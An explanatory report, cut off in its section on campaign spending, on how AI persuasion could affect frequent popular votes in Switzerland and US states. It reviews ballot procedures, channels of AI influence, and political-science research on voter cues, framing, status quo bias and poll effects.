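# Risks from AI persuasion in frequent direct-democracy votes

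## How popular votes work and what AI persuasion means

In a popular vote, citizens decide a policy question directly instead of electing representatives to decide it. Many countries hold one occasionally, typically on a treaty or a new constitution. Switzerland holds several every year, and about half of the US states let citizens place their own proposals on the ballot. Swiss and American voters decide on matters such as arms exports, tax rates and how health clinics spend their money, usually without having studied the subject.

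Campaigns for and against these proposals have long relied on posters, newspaper advertisements and, in the US, television. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also write campaign material in any quantity, argue with voters in conversation, and answer their questions about what a proposal would do. AI persuasion is any change of opinion that such systems cause, whether or not anyone intended it.

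### Initiatives and referendums

An initiative is a proposal that citizens put to a popular vote by collecting a required number of signatures. A referendum is a popular vote on a law or constitutional change that a parliament has already passed. In Switzerland, a mandatory referendum must follow whenever parliament amends the constitution. An optional referendum takes place on an ordinary law only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication. "Ballot measure", a mostly American term, refers to the question printed on the ballot, whatever procedure put it there.

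The Swiss federal ballot of 29 November 2026 included votes under all three procedures. The results in the table come from Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026).

| Question | Procedure | Majority needed for a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) from 8.1% to 8.5% to help pay for a 13th yearly state pension payment | Mandatory referendum | Voters and cantons | 55.2% no |
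| Ban noisy fireworks nationwide | Initiative | Voters and cantons | 59.8% yes, and all cantons |
| End the tax disadvantage of some married couples while keeping joint taxation | Initiative | Voters and cantons | 58.9% no |
| Ease the limits on arms exports in the War Materiel Act | Optional referendum | Voters only | 54.3% yes |

The VAT increase needed a mandatory referendum because the Swiss constitution sets the maximum rates. The type of vote also determines which answer each side wants. People who force an optional referendum campaign for a no to stop a law, while those behind an initiative need a yes, often against the advice of government and parliament.

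### From signatures to the double majority

The fireworks initiative went through the whole process for federal initiatives described on ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information portal. A committee of 7 to 27 eligible voters registers its plan with the Federal Chancellery, the government's central office, and writes the text. A federal initiative can only change the constitution, but some of Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, also allow initiatives on ordinary laws. Parliament can declare a federal initiative invalid if it violates binding international law, such as the bans on torture and slavery, or combines unrelated matters.

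Once the Chancellery has published the text in the Federal Gazette, the committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. Swiss municipalities check each signature against the electoral register and look for people who have signed twice. Some signatures are always invalid, so a careful committee collects more than 100,000.

Years may then pass before the vote, because the Federal Council (the national government) and parliament first debate the proposal. Parliament can respond with a direct or indirect counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional article. If the committee does not withdraw its initiative, both appear on the same ballot. Voters may approve both, and a further question asks which they prefer if both succeed. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law that can take effect only if the committee withdraws the initiative or voters reject it.

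The Federal Council must announce the date of a popular vote at least four months ahead. For the November 2026 ballot, Swissinfo's *Swiss voters to decide four major issues in November* (2026) listed the topics on 30 June, five months before the vote. A proposal may be several years old by then, but much of the public hears little about it until these last months.

To pass, an initiative needs a double majority, meaning a majority of the people who vote and a majority of the cantons. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so a proposal needs 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. The fireworks initiative won both majorities easily, and parliament must now write the law that puts it into effect. In November 2020, an initiative on the liability of Swiss companies for harm abroad won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

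### The Swiss and American calendars

Switzerland usually holds nationwide votes on four Sundays a year, according to Swissinfo. In March 2026 voters approved the separate taxation of spouses. The Swiss government's *Popular vote of 14 June 2026* lists an initiative to keep the population below 10 million and an amendment to the law on civilian service, the alternative to military service. The Swiss government's *Popular vote on 27 September 2026* lists two more initiatives, one on neutrality and one on food production. Voters rejected both, according to Le News' *Swiss voters to decide on four federal proposals in November* (2026). The four November proposals bring the total to eight federal decisions in under six months. Cantons and communes add questions of their own.

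American states put most of their measures on the November ballot in even-numbered years, alongside elections for Congress and state offices. The California Secretary of State (2026) listed 14 measures, which the state calls propositions, for 3 November 2026. Nine were initiatives and five came from the legislature. A Californian who completed the ballot voted on more policy questions in one sitting than a Swiss citizen did at federal level between June and the end of November.

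Ballotpedia's *2026 ballot measure count surpasses 153-measure even-year average* (2026) counted 157 statewide measures nationwide for 2026, when several states could still add more. Even-numbered years from 2014 to 2024 averaged 153, with a high of 167 in 2018. Treisman's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) counted 146 for the midterm cycle. The two counts may cover different dates, since a few states vote on measures before November. States also sometimes withdraw a measure late, as California did in June.

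Legislatures as well as citizens can put measures on the ballot. California's November 2024 ballot carried ten measures. The legislature placed five of them and citizens placed the other five by petition, according to the Rose Institute (2024), a research centre at Claremont McKenna College.

### What separates these votes from candidate elections

In most elections, the ballot shows each candidate's name and usually their party, and many voters need little more to decide. A ballot measure has a title and a choice between yes and no. Voters who don't study the proposal can still rely on a cue, a signal such as a party's or the government's recommendation. But they have to find it elsewhere, for instance in the official booklet that Swiss voters receive.

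Political parties do not campaign in every popular vote. In *Why direct democracy is also a stage for political parties*, Paulissen checked whether each of the six largest Swiss parties had advertised in newspapers or on social media before 33 federal votes held between September 2020 and June 2023. They had in 89 of 198 cases. Parties were more likely to advertise the more coverage a vote received in 25 Swiss news outlets during the 12 weeks before it. At least three of the six parties advertised in eight of the ten votes with the most coverage, while two or fewer did in six of the ten with the least. Across 24 referendums in eight other European countries, parties with seats in parliament campaigned in 108 of 196 possible cases.

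Paulissen's figures suggest that parties advertise least on the questions that the press also neglects. On those questions, a well-funded group or a chatbot would face less competition. The figures do not measure how often voters could have learned a party's view, because a party that buys no advertisements may still publish a recommendation.

A second difference is that one ballot can mix many subjects. Each Swiss initiative must keep to one matter, but the ballot as a whole can still cover many. California's 2026 ballot combined borrowing for immunology research with identity checks for voters and spending rules for community clinics. Some measures also affect one another. Proposition 40 would impose a one-time tax on certain taxpayers, while Proposition 42 would prohibit certain retroactive state taxes. Voters cannot rely on party alone to decide every question on a ballot like this, and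 knowing one subject well helps them little with the others.

Campaigns are also short. In California, an initiative with enough verified signatures formally qualifies 131 days before the general election, which is close to the Swiss minimum of four months' notice. Parties and well-known politicians, by contrast, have had years to form a reputation. Opinion on a measure can shift considerably during a campaign. The initiative on married couples' taxes led in early polls, but Le News' *Swiss voters turn against a plan to end the marriage tax penalty* (2026) reported nine days before the vote that it had lost its lead, and 58.9% of voters rejected it. Advertising, government advice and second thoughts could each have contributed, but the shift alone does not show which did.

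Turnout in Switzerland varies with the topic. It reached 58.9% on 14 June 2026, compared with an average of 48.5% for 2020 to 2024 (Lavanchy, 2026, *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*). Voters rejected the population cap, an initiative from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, with 54.8% against and no majority of cantons in favour. In a Swissinfo interview after the vote, the interviewer noted that the party had mobilised people beyond its usual base. Because different Swiss votes draw somewhat different voters, a campaign can gain by bringing its supporters to the polls as well as by changing minds. Most American measures are voted on the same day as candidate races, so those races do more to determine who turns up, though voters can leave any measure blank.

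The June campaign also offers an example of framing, which means presenting the same proposal so that one consideration stands out. *Early vote tally shows Switzerland rejecting bid to cap population* (Keaten, 2026) mentions the initiative's nickname, the "Swiss Brexit". That name makes voters think first of relations with the European Union, while the official title, "No to a Switzerland of 10 million!", emphasizes crowding.

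### Four channels of AI persuasion

AI systems can reach voters in several ways, which differ in who controls the message and what voters know about it.

The most direct way to persuade voters with AI is a chatbot run by a campaign. The campaign instructs a language model to argue for a yes or a no, and voters talk with it on a website or in a messaging service. Unlike a leaflet, the chatbot can respond to a voter's particular doubts. Its weakness is reach, the share of voters who receive a message. People have to agree to the conversation and stay in it, and those most willing to do so may already support the campaign.

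AI-written or AI-targeted advertising reaches people who have not asked for it. A campaign can have a model draft hundreds of versions of an advertisement and keep the ones that do best in tests. It can also use AI to predict which voters will respond to which version, so that parents see one about schools and pensioners see one about pensions. The voter sees a short message and cannot reply to it. The number of people it reaches depends largely on the campaign's budget and the advertising platform's rules.

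With AI assistants and AI overviews, the voter starts the exchange by asking a question. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, and an AI overview is a machine-written summary that a search engine shows above its links. Even if no campaign is involved and the company behind the product has no view on the proposal, an answer can influence a vote by leaving something out or misstating what a yes vote would do. Because many people ask the same few products similar questions, an error or slight bias could push them all in the same direction. Campaigns may also try to influence the answers by publishing material for the models to find.

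Fake accounts and synthetic media work by deception. Fake accounts can make a fringe opinion look common, and language models make it easy to give each account its own writing style. Synthetic media is images, audio or video made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. Fake accounts and synthetic media are both useful in a covert campaign, which tries to influence a vote while hiding who is behind it. A foreign government may prefer these methods because they can hide its involvement, although domestic groups can use them too.

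The channels can overlap. For example, a fake account may post an AI-written advertisement or direct people to a chatbot that conceals its sponsor. Distinguishing the channels is still useful because evidence about one is of little use in judging another. Even if a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot changes opinions, a three-line advertisement from the same model may not.

### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

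Asking people whether a message persuaded them is unreliable. Comparing those who saw it with those who did not is also unreliable, because people who choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot, for example, may already have differed from everyone else. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by assigning people at random to receive the message or not.

Researchers recruit participants and commonly begin by asking for their opinion on a proposal, often on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). A computer then assigns each person at random to one of two groups. The treatment group might talk with a model that argues for the proposal, and the control group with a model that discusses something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again. Because only chance separated the groups, they should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else,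 apart from the conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between their average opinions:

persuasion effect = average opinion in the treatment group − average opinion in the control group

If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the estimated effect is 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of opinion (a standard deviation of 30 points), the margin of error from chance is about 2.6 points either way, so the true effect would probably lie between 7 and 13. The estimate also depends on what the control group receives. A chatbot will look more persuasive when compared with an irrelevant conversation than with a well-written leaflet for the same side.

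Some researchers question participants again after days or weeks to measure persistence, the share of the effect that remains after a given time. If a gap of 10 points has shrunk to 4 a month later, persistence at one month is 40%. Even a lasting effect comes from somewhat artificial conditions. Participants are usually paid for their attention, and no opposing campaign contacts them during the session. They also report an opinion rather than cast a vote.

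A ten-point shift on the opinion scale is not the same as a shift of ten percent of votes, because the scale measures how strongly people favour a proposal, while the ballot records only which side they are on. Suppose that everyone above 50 votes yes, and that a message moves each of 100 voters up by 10 points, except the few already near the top of the scale. The only votes that change are those of people who started above 40 but no higher than 50.

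| Opinions of 100 voters before the message | Yes votes before | Yes votes after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 voters at 20, and 50 at 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 voters at 20, 40 at 45, and 30 at 80 | 30 | 70 |

In the first row, where the electorate is divided, the message changes how people feel without changing any votes. In the last row, many voters lean only slightly towards no, and the same message more than doubles the yes side. In the middle row, a ten-point shift changes ten votes in a hundred, but only because one voter in ten happened to stand between 40 and 50.

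Converting points into votes is even harder because real messages do not move everyone equally. An average shift of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by about 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all. Movement among people who already supported the proposal raises the average without adding votes. Some researchers therefore also ask participants how they would vote, and report the difference between the groups in percentage points of voting intention. This measure is closer to an election result, but it still covers only the effect on people who received the message.

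## How voters decide on questions they know little about

Research on popular votes describes two ways voters decide on an unfamiliar proposal, and a persuasive message has to work through these. Voters can follow a cue from a party, the government or a well-known interest group, or do the opposite if they distrust its source. They can also weigh the arguments for and against. Psychologists call using cues heuristic processing and weighing arguments systematic processing. They expect systematic processing mainly from people who know enough to follow the debate and care enough to try, because it takes more effort.

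A false claim about who supports a proposal can mislead voters who rely on cues, even if no argument would have moved them. Voters who weigh arguments may ignore such a claim but still believe an invented statistic. Many people use cues and arguments together, and how much they rely on each depends on the question, the campaign and what they know.

### A cue in place of knowledge

The best-known evidence that voters rely on cues comes from California, where five rival initiatives on insurance reform were on the ballot in November 1988. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists backed different ones. For *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia questioned 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He tested what they knew about the measures' content and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported.

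Some voters who knew little about the content of the measure could correctly state the industry's position on it, and they voted much like people who knew the content well. Equally uninformed voters who did not know the industry's position were much less likely to vote that way. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (2025), Petitpas and Sciarini summarise knowing the industry's position as a shortcut that let voters of low competence imitate voters of high competence.

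The insurers' position worked as a cue because their interests were easy to guess. A driver who wanted cheaper premiums could assume that a measure insurers opposed would probably cost them money, without knowing how the measure worked. This reasoning fails when voters don't know who is behind a proposal, or when a sponsor conceals its identity with a friendly-sounding name.

Lupia did not randomly assign who knew the industry's position, so the people who knew it may also have followed the news more closely or known things his questions missed. Copying well-informed voters helps only if those voters chose well for themselves. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013), a later American study, reports that voters made only limited use of endorsements as cues on three ballot measures.

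### A familiar reform and a technical one

In Switzerland, the most prominent cues come from parties. The major ones recommend how to vote in practically every federal vote. *Party, policy – or both?* (Kriesi and Colombo, 2017) examined how these recommendations compete with arguments in two votes. One was on a tougher asylum law, which most voters found familiar and easy to understand, and the other was on a technical reform of corporate taxes.

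In panel surveys, interviewers questioned each respondent at the start of the three-month campaign and again immediately after the vote. The analysis covers 1,092 people for the asylum law and 1,001 for the tax reform. Respondents rated how likely they were ever to vote for each of the main parties and how far they agreed with the main arguments on both sides.

The table shows how strongly party leaning and opinions on the arguments were associated with support for each reform, among respondents who knew their party's position. Each figure is the increase in the probability of support, in percentage points, for a shift of one standard deviation. A shift of that size is roughly the distance between an average voter and one who leans further in that direction than five out of six others.

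| | Asylum law, start | Asylum law, end | Tax reform, start | Tax reform, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the parties in favour | 7.6 | 24.0 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| Agreeing with the arguments in favour | 40.5 | 70.4 | 41.2 | 54.4 |

Party leaning mattered about twice as much at the start of the tax campaign as at the start of the asylum campaign, which fits the idea that people rely more on cues when a question is hard. Among respondents who did not know their party's position, party leaning had no significant effect in either vote. By the end of the campaigns, more than three quarters of respondents knew their party's position.

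The figures for arguments are larger throughout. Kriesi and Colombo warn against comparing the two rows directly because they measure different things. But the results rule out the simplest version of the cue theory, in which voters copy their party's recommendation and ignore the content.

However, party loyalty also affected which arguments people accepted. Among respondents who started with the same view of the arguments, those closer to a party later moved towards that party's arguments. The difference between the two ends of the party spectrum was about 12% of the argument scale for the asylum law and 19% for the tax reform. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people consider the arguments but in a way that protects a position they already want to hold. The best-informed respondents reasoned this way more than the others on asylum, but knowledge made little difference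 on taxes.

The surveys cannot show whether people voted according to the arguments or adopted arguments that fit a choice they had already made. The second interview also took place after everyone knew the result, which may have affected the answers.

*Referendum campaigns can end up convincing voters* (Colombo and Kriesi, 2017), an article for general readers, concludes that giving citizens more information will not necessarily produce better-considered opinions, and recommends more discussion between the two sides. The finding is also partly reassuring, since voters who reject good arguments for partisan reasons will reject many manipulative ones too.

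Experiments have produced conflicting results on how strong this filter is. Petitpas and Sciarini describe one by Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014) in which voters received substantial policy information that contradicted their party's position on an initiative. Their opinions moved away from the party's until they no longer differed from those of a control group. In a more recent experiment during a California initiative campaign, Barbieri and colleagues (2025) found instead that party cues overrode policy information, especially among people with strong party ties and weak opinions on the question itself.

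### One-sided and balanced campaigns

Two votes are too few to show how much depends on the campaign. *Campaign Effects in Direct-Democratic Votes in Switzerland* (Sciarini and Tresch, 2011) compared 25 federal votes on foreign policy, Europe and immigration held between 1992 and 2006. It used surveys taken after each vote, with more than 14,000 voters in total, to examine who had voted for opening the country to the outside world and who had voted against.

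Sciarini and Tresch started from a theory by the American political scientist John Zaller, which separates receiving a message from accepting it. Well-informed people receive more political messages, but they recognise and reject those that conflict with their outlook. Poorly informed people receive fewer and tend to accept the ones they do receive. Sciarini and Tresch scored each voter's knowledge of the proposal from 0 to 5, for example by asking what it was about and why they had voted as they did.

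Party leaning predicted little about how the least informed people voted. In the 13 votes where the left and the moderate right both favoured openness, the least informed supporters of the left and of the conservative right differed by only about 19 percentage points, compared with 70 among the best informed. In the seven votes where the moderate right sided with the conservatives against the left, the gap was about 5 points among the least informed and 64 among the best informed. In the other five votes, all the governing parties favoured openness, and support for it rose with knowledge in every camp.

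Sciarini and Tresch measured the balance of each campaign by counting advertisements in six daily newspapers during the final month. In balanced campaigns, 79% of the best-informed left-wing voters chose openness, compared with 10% of the best-informed conservatives, while the least informed on both sides voted much alike. When more than two thirds of the advertisements favoured openness, the least informed conservatives were as likely to vote for it as people on the left, although the best informed conservatives overwhelmingly rejected it. When most advertisements opposed openness, the least informed left-wing voters often voted against it, but the best informed did not.

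About 30% of the voters had no clear party leaning. As they became better informed, they moved towards whichever party coalition was dominant, supporting openness in some votes and opposing it in others. They were no more resistant to the campaign than voters who had a party leaning.

Sciarini and Tresch could not experiment with real campaigns, and the side with more advertisements may also have had the more popular cause. Their comparison of balanced and one-sided campaigns covers only 20 votes, and many individual estimates are not statistically significant. The overall pattern still fits Zaller's theory closely, which suggests that a dominant message will move poorly informed voters most when they hear little else.

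### What voters learn in the last forty days

Petitpas and Sciarini interviewed a new random sample from a larger panel on each of the last forty days before four votes. They interviewed about 40 people a day in California (1,624 in total) and 59 in Switzerland (2,408 in total). This let them follow opinion more closely than a survey taken after a vote, which shows what people knew by the end, or repeated interviews with the same people, which show that something changed between interviews but not when.

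The Californian votes, in November 2022, were on two competing initiatives to legalise sports betting. Proposition 26 would have allowed it in Native American casinos and Proposition 27 online. The Swiss votes, in June 2023, were on a climate law and an internationally agreed minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies.

Knowledge rose in all four campaigns but ended at very different levels. Shortly before the vote, about 80% of Swiss respondents who felt close to a party knew its position on the climate law, and just over half knew its position on the minimum tax. In California, a majority still could not give their party's position on either proposition the day before the election. To explain the difference, Petitpas and Sciarini point to the greater involvement of Swiss parties and the Swiss government, which openly takes sides. In California, interest groups lead the campaigns,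 and voters have to divide their attention between ballot measures and candidates.

Respondents also gave their views on six arguments about each measure, three for and three against, without learning who had made them. The researchers checked whether each person's vote, or intended vote, matched their party's recommendation and their own view of the arguments. The table shows the results over all forty days as percentages of respondents.

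| | Matched both | Matched party only | Matched arguments only | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss climate law | 46.4 | 24.2 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Swiss minimum tax | 32.6 | 26.6 | 11.7 | 29.1 |
| California Proposition 27 | 47.0 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 24.4 |
| California Proposition 26 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 53.0 |

Proposition 26 stands out because the Democratic Party took no position on it, and the table counts Democratic supporters as having no recommendation to match. Without a party cue, most people still did not successfully fall back on the arguments. Even by the end of the campaign, a majority of respondents were voting in a way that did not fit their own answers about the arguments.

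The "neither" column overstates how many people contradicted themselves, because it also includes people with mixed views on the arguments, the few who had not decided, and people interviewed weeks before the vote. Respondents in the "party" columns were not necessarily following their party. Nearly two thirds of respondents matched their party on Proposition 27, though most did not know the party's position. Some probably shared its general outlook, and others may have preferred to leave the law as it was.

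The two Swiss votes illustrate the difference a campaign makes. The Swiss People's Party fought hard against the climate law, and voters heard both sides. The campaign on the minimum tax was quiet, and 94% of newspaper advertisements supported the tax. Voters had less chance to learn their party's position, and more of them voted in a way that matched neither that position nor their own opinions.

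Voters did learn in all four cases. As knowledge of the arguments increased, a larger share of people voted in line with their views. Where parties had given a recommendation, learning it made people more likely to follow it. Petitpas and Sciarini see this mainly as a sign that campaigns enlighten voters, but they also note that people who follow their party more closely may be thinking less for themselves.

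### How wording and framing affect a vote

The ballot title and summary are the only campaign material that nearly every voter sees, and some voters see nothing else. This gives whoever writes them unusual influence, which is why many jurisdictions regulate the task.

The wording of a ballot title can affect how people vote, including on a hotly contested matter, according to an experiment by Hastings and Cann (2014) in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*. The Journalist's Resource reports the finding in *State ballot questions and the power of wording*.

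In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, Burnett and Kogan (2015) varied the text on the ballot and also showed some participants endorsements from prominent interest groups, which made the experiment more like a real campaign. The wording could change the outcome of a vote, even on divisive social questions about individual rights, but its effect was much smaller among participants who saw the endorsements.

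Suppose that 55% of people support a measure under one title and 47% under another, a framing effect of 8 percentage points. If support is 51% and 49% among people who also know who endorses the measure, the effect has fallen to 2 points because the endorsements gave them another basis for their decision.

Wording should therefore matter least in a prominent campaign with well-known supporters and opponents, and most for an obscure measure far down a long ballot. Swiss voters receive the government's recommendation with their voting papers, so they are more like the participants who saw endorsements. A Californian who first reads a minor proposition in the voting booth is more like those who saw only the text.

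Researchers also look for differences in ballot wording at real elections. In 2010, courts ordered California to change the ballot language for Proposition 22, on state and local tax revenues, and Proposition 23, on the state's global-warming law. Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its voters read different descriptions from other Californians. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses this mistake as a natural experiment to study how framing affects votes and how far a prominent campaign can limit that effect. The comparison involves actual votes, but Fresno's voters also differ from other Californians in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

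Disputes over ballot wording continue because a small effect can decide a close vote. In 2026, Republicans in Virginia sued over the wording of a measure to redraw the state's congressional districts, arguing that it was not neutral. The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* reports that voters approved the measure with 51%, before the state's highest court found that the legislature had bypassed the proper procedure. Wording that moved just over one voter in a hundred from no to yes would have decided the result, though nobody has shown that the wording had this effect.

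Campaigns can also frame a proposal without changing the ballot wording. During a 2010 campaign on expelling foreigners convicted of certain crimes, the Swiss People's Party asked on posters whether "Ivan S, rapist" would soon be a Swiss citizen. The posters drew attention to one frightening case and away from the legal rules voters were deciding on. Opponents could answer with their own frame, and in a balanced campaign most voters will see both.

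### Why doubt favours a no vote

People who do not understand a proposal have a sensible reason to reject it, because they know roughly how things work now but cannot judge what would change if it passed. Voting no also leaves open the possibility of a better proposal later. The resulting preference for leaving things as they are, known as status quo bias, gives opponents an advantage. They may need to raise only one convincing doubt about the cost, the wording or an unintended consequence, while supporters have to defend the whole text.

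Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz tested this inequality in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021). In the first of two survey experiments, they telephoned 956 Massachusetts voters a week before the 2012 election and asked about three ballot initiatives. Their results suggest that arguments for voting no are more effective than arguments for voting yes, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource.

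The same inequality helps to explain why support for initiatives usually falls during a campaign. At first, most people react to the aim, which a committee will have chosen for its appeal. Later they hear objections to the details. gfs.bern's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 8 March 2026* recorded such a shift on a Swiss initiative to protect cash. Supporters mainly cited personal freedom. The objections that gained support were that the text was legally imprecise and that parliament's counter-proposal already protected cash enough.

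Support can also fall because the government and most parties often oppose an initiative, and voters who learn their recommendations during the campaign tend to move towards no. The cash initiative fits this explanation too. Support stayed firm among Swiss People's Party supporters, whose party backed it, while opposition hardened among supporters of other parties. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to check whether people turn against a proposal even when their own party supports it.

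Polls on the initiative to cap the Swiss population show a smaller shift. Nine days before the June vote, Le News' *No Switzerland of 10m* (2026) reported that a slim majority intended to reject it, and 54.8% did. Late doubts may have added to the no vote, but the difference is small enough that polling error or who turned out could also explain it.

Voters sometimes approve measures they know little about, despite status quo bias. Switzerland's 2023 minimum tax was technical and unfamiliar, and only about half of party supporters knew their party's position on it, but it passed with 78.5% of the vote. The government and most parties recommended a yes, and almost nobody campaigned against it. Californians, by contrast, rejected Propositions 26 and 27, with 67% and 82.3% voting no, after rival gambling interests campaigned against each other. Doubt seems to help the no side mainly when someone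 raises it and voters have no trusted recommendation to weigh against it.

This gives an advantage to anyone who wants to stop a proposal, because confusing voters can be enough and is easier than convincing them. It helps opponents of a new law in an optional referendum as much as a government resisting an initiative.

### How expected results influence votes

Voters who know little about a proposal may take its popularity in polls as a sign of its quality, which is known as the bandwagon effect. Others may sympathize with the losing side and support it, which is known as the underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, link the bandwagon effect to the use of shortcuts and the underdog effect to a sense of fairness.

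The political scientist Oliver Strijbis, of Franklin University in Switzerland, tested both effects in three survey experiments on popular votes, with 4,000 participants in total. He published the results in *Electoral Studies*, and La Télé's *Les mauvais sondages influencent les électeurs lors des votations* (2026) reported them. The experiments covered initiatives to reduce the radio and television fee, to ban fireworks, and to hold multinational companies liable for their conduct. Participants received different information about how likely each initiative was to succeed.

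When people learned that an initiative was certain to fail, their support for it fell. Strijbis calls this a "Titanic effect". He found signs of a bandwagon effect when people expected an initiative to succeed, but it was weak and not statistically significant. He found no underdog effect. Strijbis advises committees that are losing ground in the polls not to rally supporters by warning of defeat, since this could reduce support further.

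The finding suggests that when doubts reduce early support for an initiative, a poll publicising the decline might lead some of the remaining supporters to give up. But the effect appeared when participants believed that defeat was certain, and polls rarely create that impression when a vote is close. An initiative already heading for a clear defeat would lose by more, but the Titanic effect could decide a result only if many voters believed that a competitive proposal had no chance.

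That could happen through error or deception. Strijbis points out that few organisations conduct polls on Swiss votes, so one badly skewed result may go uncorrected. He knows of no case of a poll being falsified to influence a Swiss vote, and he does not regard the effect of honest polls as manipulation. Voters' expectations can also differ from the polls. In the March 2026 survey, gfs.bern found 54% against the initiative on the broadcasting fee and 44% in favour, yet many voters expected it to pass.

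### Which voters and questions are most open to persuasion

Voters are probably easiest to persuade when they know neither what a proposal would do nor where a party or group they trust stands on it. In Lupia's study, uninformed voters could make up for missing knowledge with one reliable cue. Without one, they had little to check a message against. Weak party ties also make voters easier to persuade, though strong ties offer only limited protection to voters who don't know their party's position.

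More voters are in this position when a question is technical and unfamiliar, especially if parties stay silent and most of the messages come from one side. The votes on Proposition 26 and the Swiss minimum tax each had some of these features, though the surveys don't show that a campaign misled anyone in either case. Fewer voters are in this position in a long-running dispute over immigration, because many already have an opinion and most can guess where their party stands.

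Some of the most persuadable people do not vote. Kriesi and Colombo found that respondents who did not know their party's position were less likely to take part, particularly in the vote on corporate taxes. A message that changes these people's opinions affects the result only if they also vote. This protection may be weaker in the United States, where candidate races bring many of them to the polls anyway.

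There is also strong evidence that campaigns often lead voters back to their existing loyalties. Selb, Kriesi and colleagues (2009), in *Partisan choices in a direct-democratic campaign*, followed 1,725 Swiss citizens before, during and after the 2006 campaign on the asylum law. As people learned more, their voting intentions moved sharply towards the party leanings they had reported at the start. People whose views on foreigners conflicted with their party usually sided with the party.

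Total support in the sample hardly changed, at 66% before the campaign, 61% at its height and 65% in the vote, even though individual voters were moving in both directions. A campaign can therefore have large effects on individuals while leaving the result where party loyalties would have put it. To change the result, a persuasive message would have to work against those loyalties and against opponents who are reminding voters of them.

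However, the asylum law was a favourable case for this kind of stability. Swiss citizens had already voted on asylum in 1987, 1999 and 2002, and left and right were clearly opposed. Selb and colleagues also excluded respondents who had no party preference, were undecided or abstained. Politically active citizens were heavily over-represented among the rest. The results are good evidence that partisans are hard to move on a familiar question, but much weaker evidence about how undecided voters with no party preference respond to a technical question.

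## What campaign spending buys

Campaigns pay to put arguments and cues in front of voters, so their past spending is evidence of how much messages can shift a popular vote. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret it since at least the 1980s, mainly because campaigns choose how much to spend. A side that is sure it will win or lose has little reason to spend heavily, while one that expects a close result may spend everything it can raise.

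### Why money and votes are hard to compare

Suppose that every million francs spent on a yes campaign adds two percentage points to the yes vote. Three committees start with different levels of support, and those with less support spend more.

| Proposal | Yes vote without a campaign | Spending for a yes | Yes vote with the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Nothing | 60% |
| B | 53% | 2 million | 57% |
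| C | 46% | 4 million | 54% |

Each extra million spent added two points to the yes share. But a researcher who saw only the spending and the results would find that each extra million went with a yes share 1.5 points lower, and might conclude that advertising backfires. To find the true effect, the researcher would need to know how the proposals would have done without a campaign, which no official record shows.

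The error can also make spending look more effective than it is. If donors prefer causes that are already popular, well-funded proposals will win more often even if the money achieves nothing. Economists call this kind of problem endogeneity. Spending depends partly on the expected result, so it cannot be treated as an independent cause of the result.

In 1982 the Swiss political scientist Hans Peter Hertig claimed that wealthy interests could buy a popular vote. He had compared the results of 40 votes with the number of advertisements in three newspapers during the final week of each campaign. *Can't buy me votes?* (Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, 2021) calls his study provocative but methodologically weak. Hertig had not allowed for how each side expected the vote to go.

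### Money for a yes and money for a no

American researchers long believed that spending against a measure works and spending in favour is mostly wasted, which status quo bias could explain. Elisabeth Gerber was more sceptical about money in general in *The Populist Paradox* (1999). According to *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2012), she argued that spending by groups with plenty of money but few grassroots members had no effect on whether an initiative passed, and might even harm its chances.

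Later work attributes the apparent weakness of yes money to the problem in the table above. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2011) points out that supporters spend more when their initiative would otherwise be likely to fail. The paper analyses Californian propositions from 1976 to 2004 using instrumental variables. This technique relies on something that affects how much a campaign spends but has no other connection with the result, and uses only the differences in spending that it explains. After correcting for strategic spending in this way, the paper found that money for and against initiatives was equally effective. However, the technique can make the estimates worse if the chosen influence also affects votes by some other route.

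Television advertising can also help address this problem, because the same proposition receives more of it in some regions than in others. *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?* (Stratmann 2006) uses this variation in California between 2000 and 2004. Once the analysis accounts for each region's usual leanings, a proposition's overall popularity cannot explain why it did better in one region than in another. Stratmann found that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. A campaign might still buy more airtime where it already expects to gain, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

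To reduce that risk, *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps* (Aspuru and Navarro, 2023) looks at counties whose television comes mainly from another state. A few Californian counties, for example, are in the media market of Reno, Nevada. Campaigns have little reason to advertise a Californian proposition there, so these voters see fewer advertisements than their Californian neighbours for reasons unrelated to their politics.

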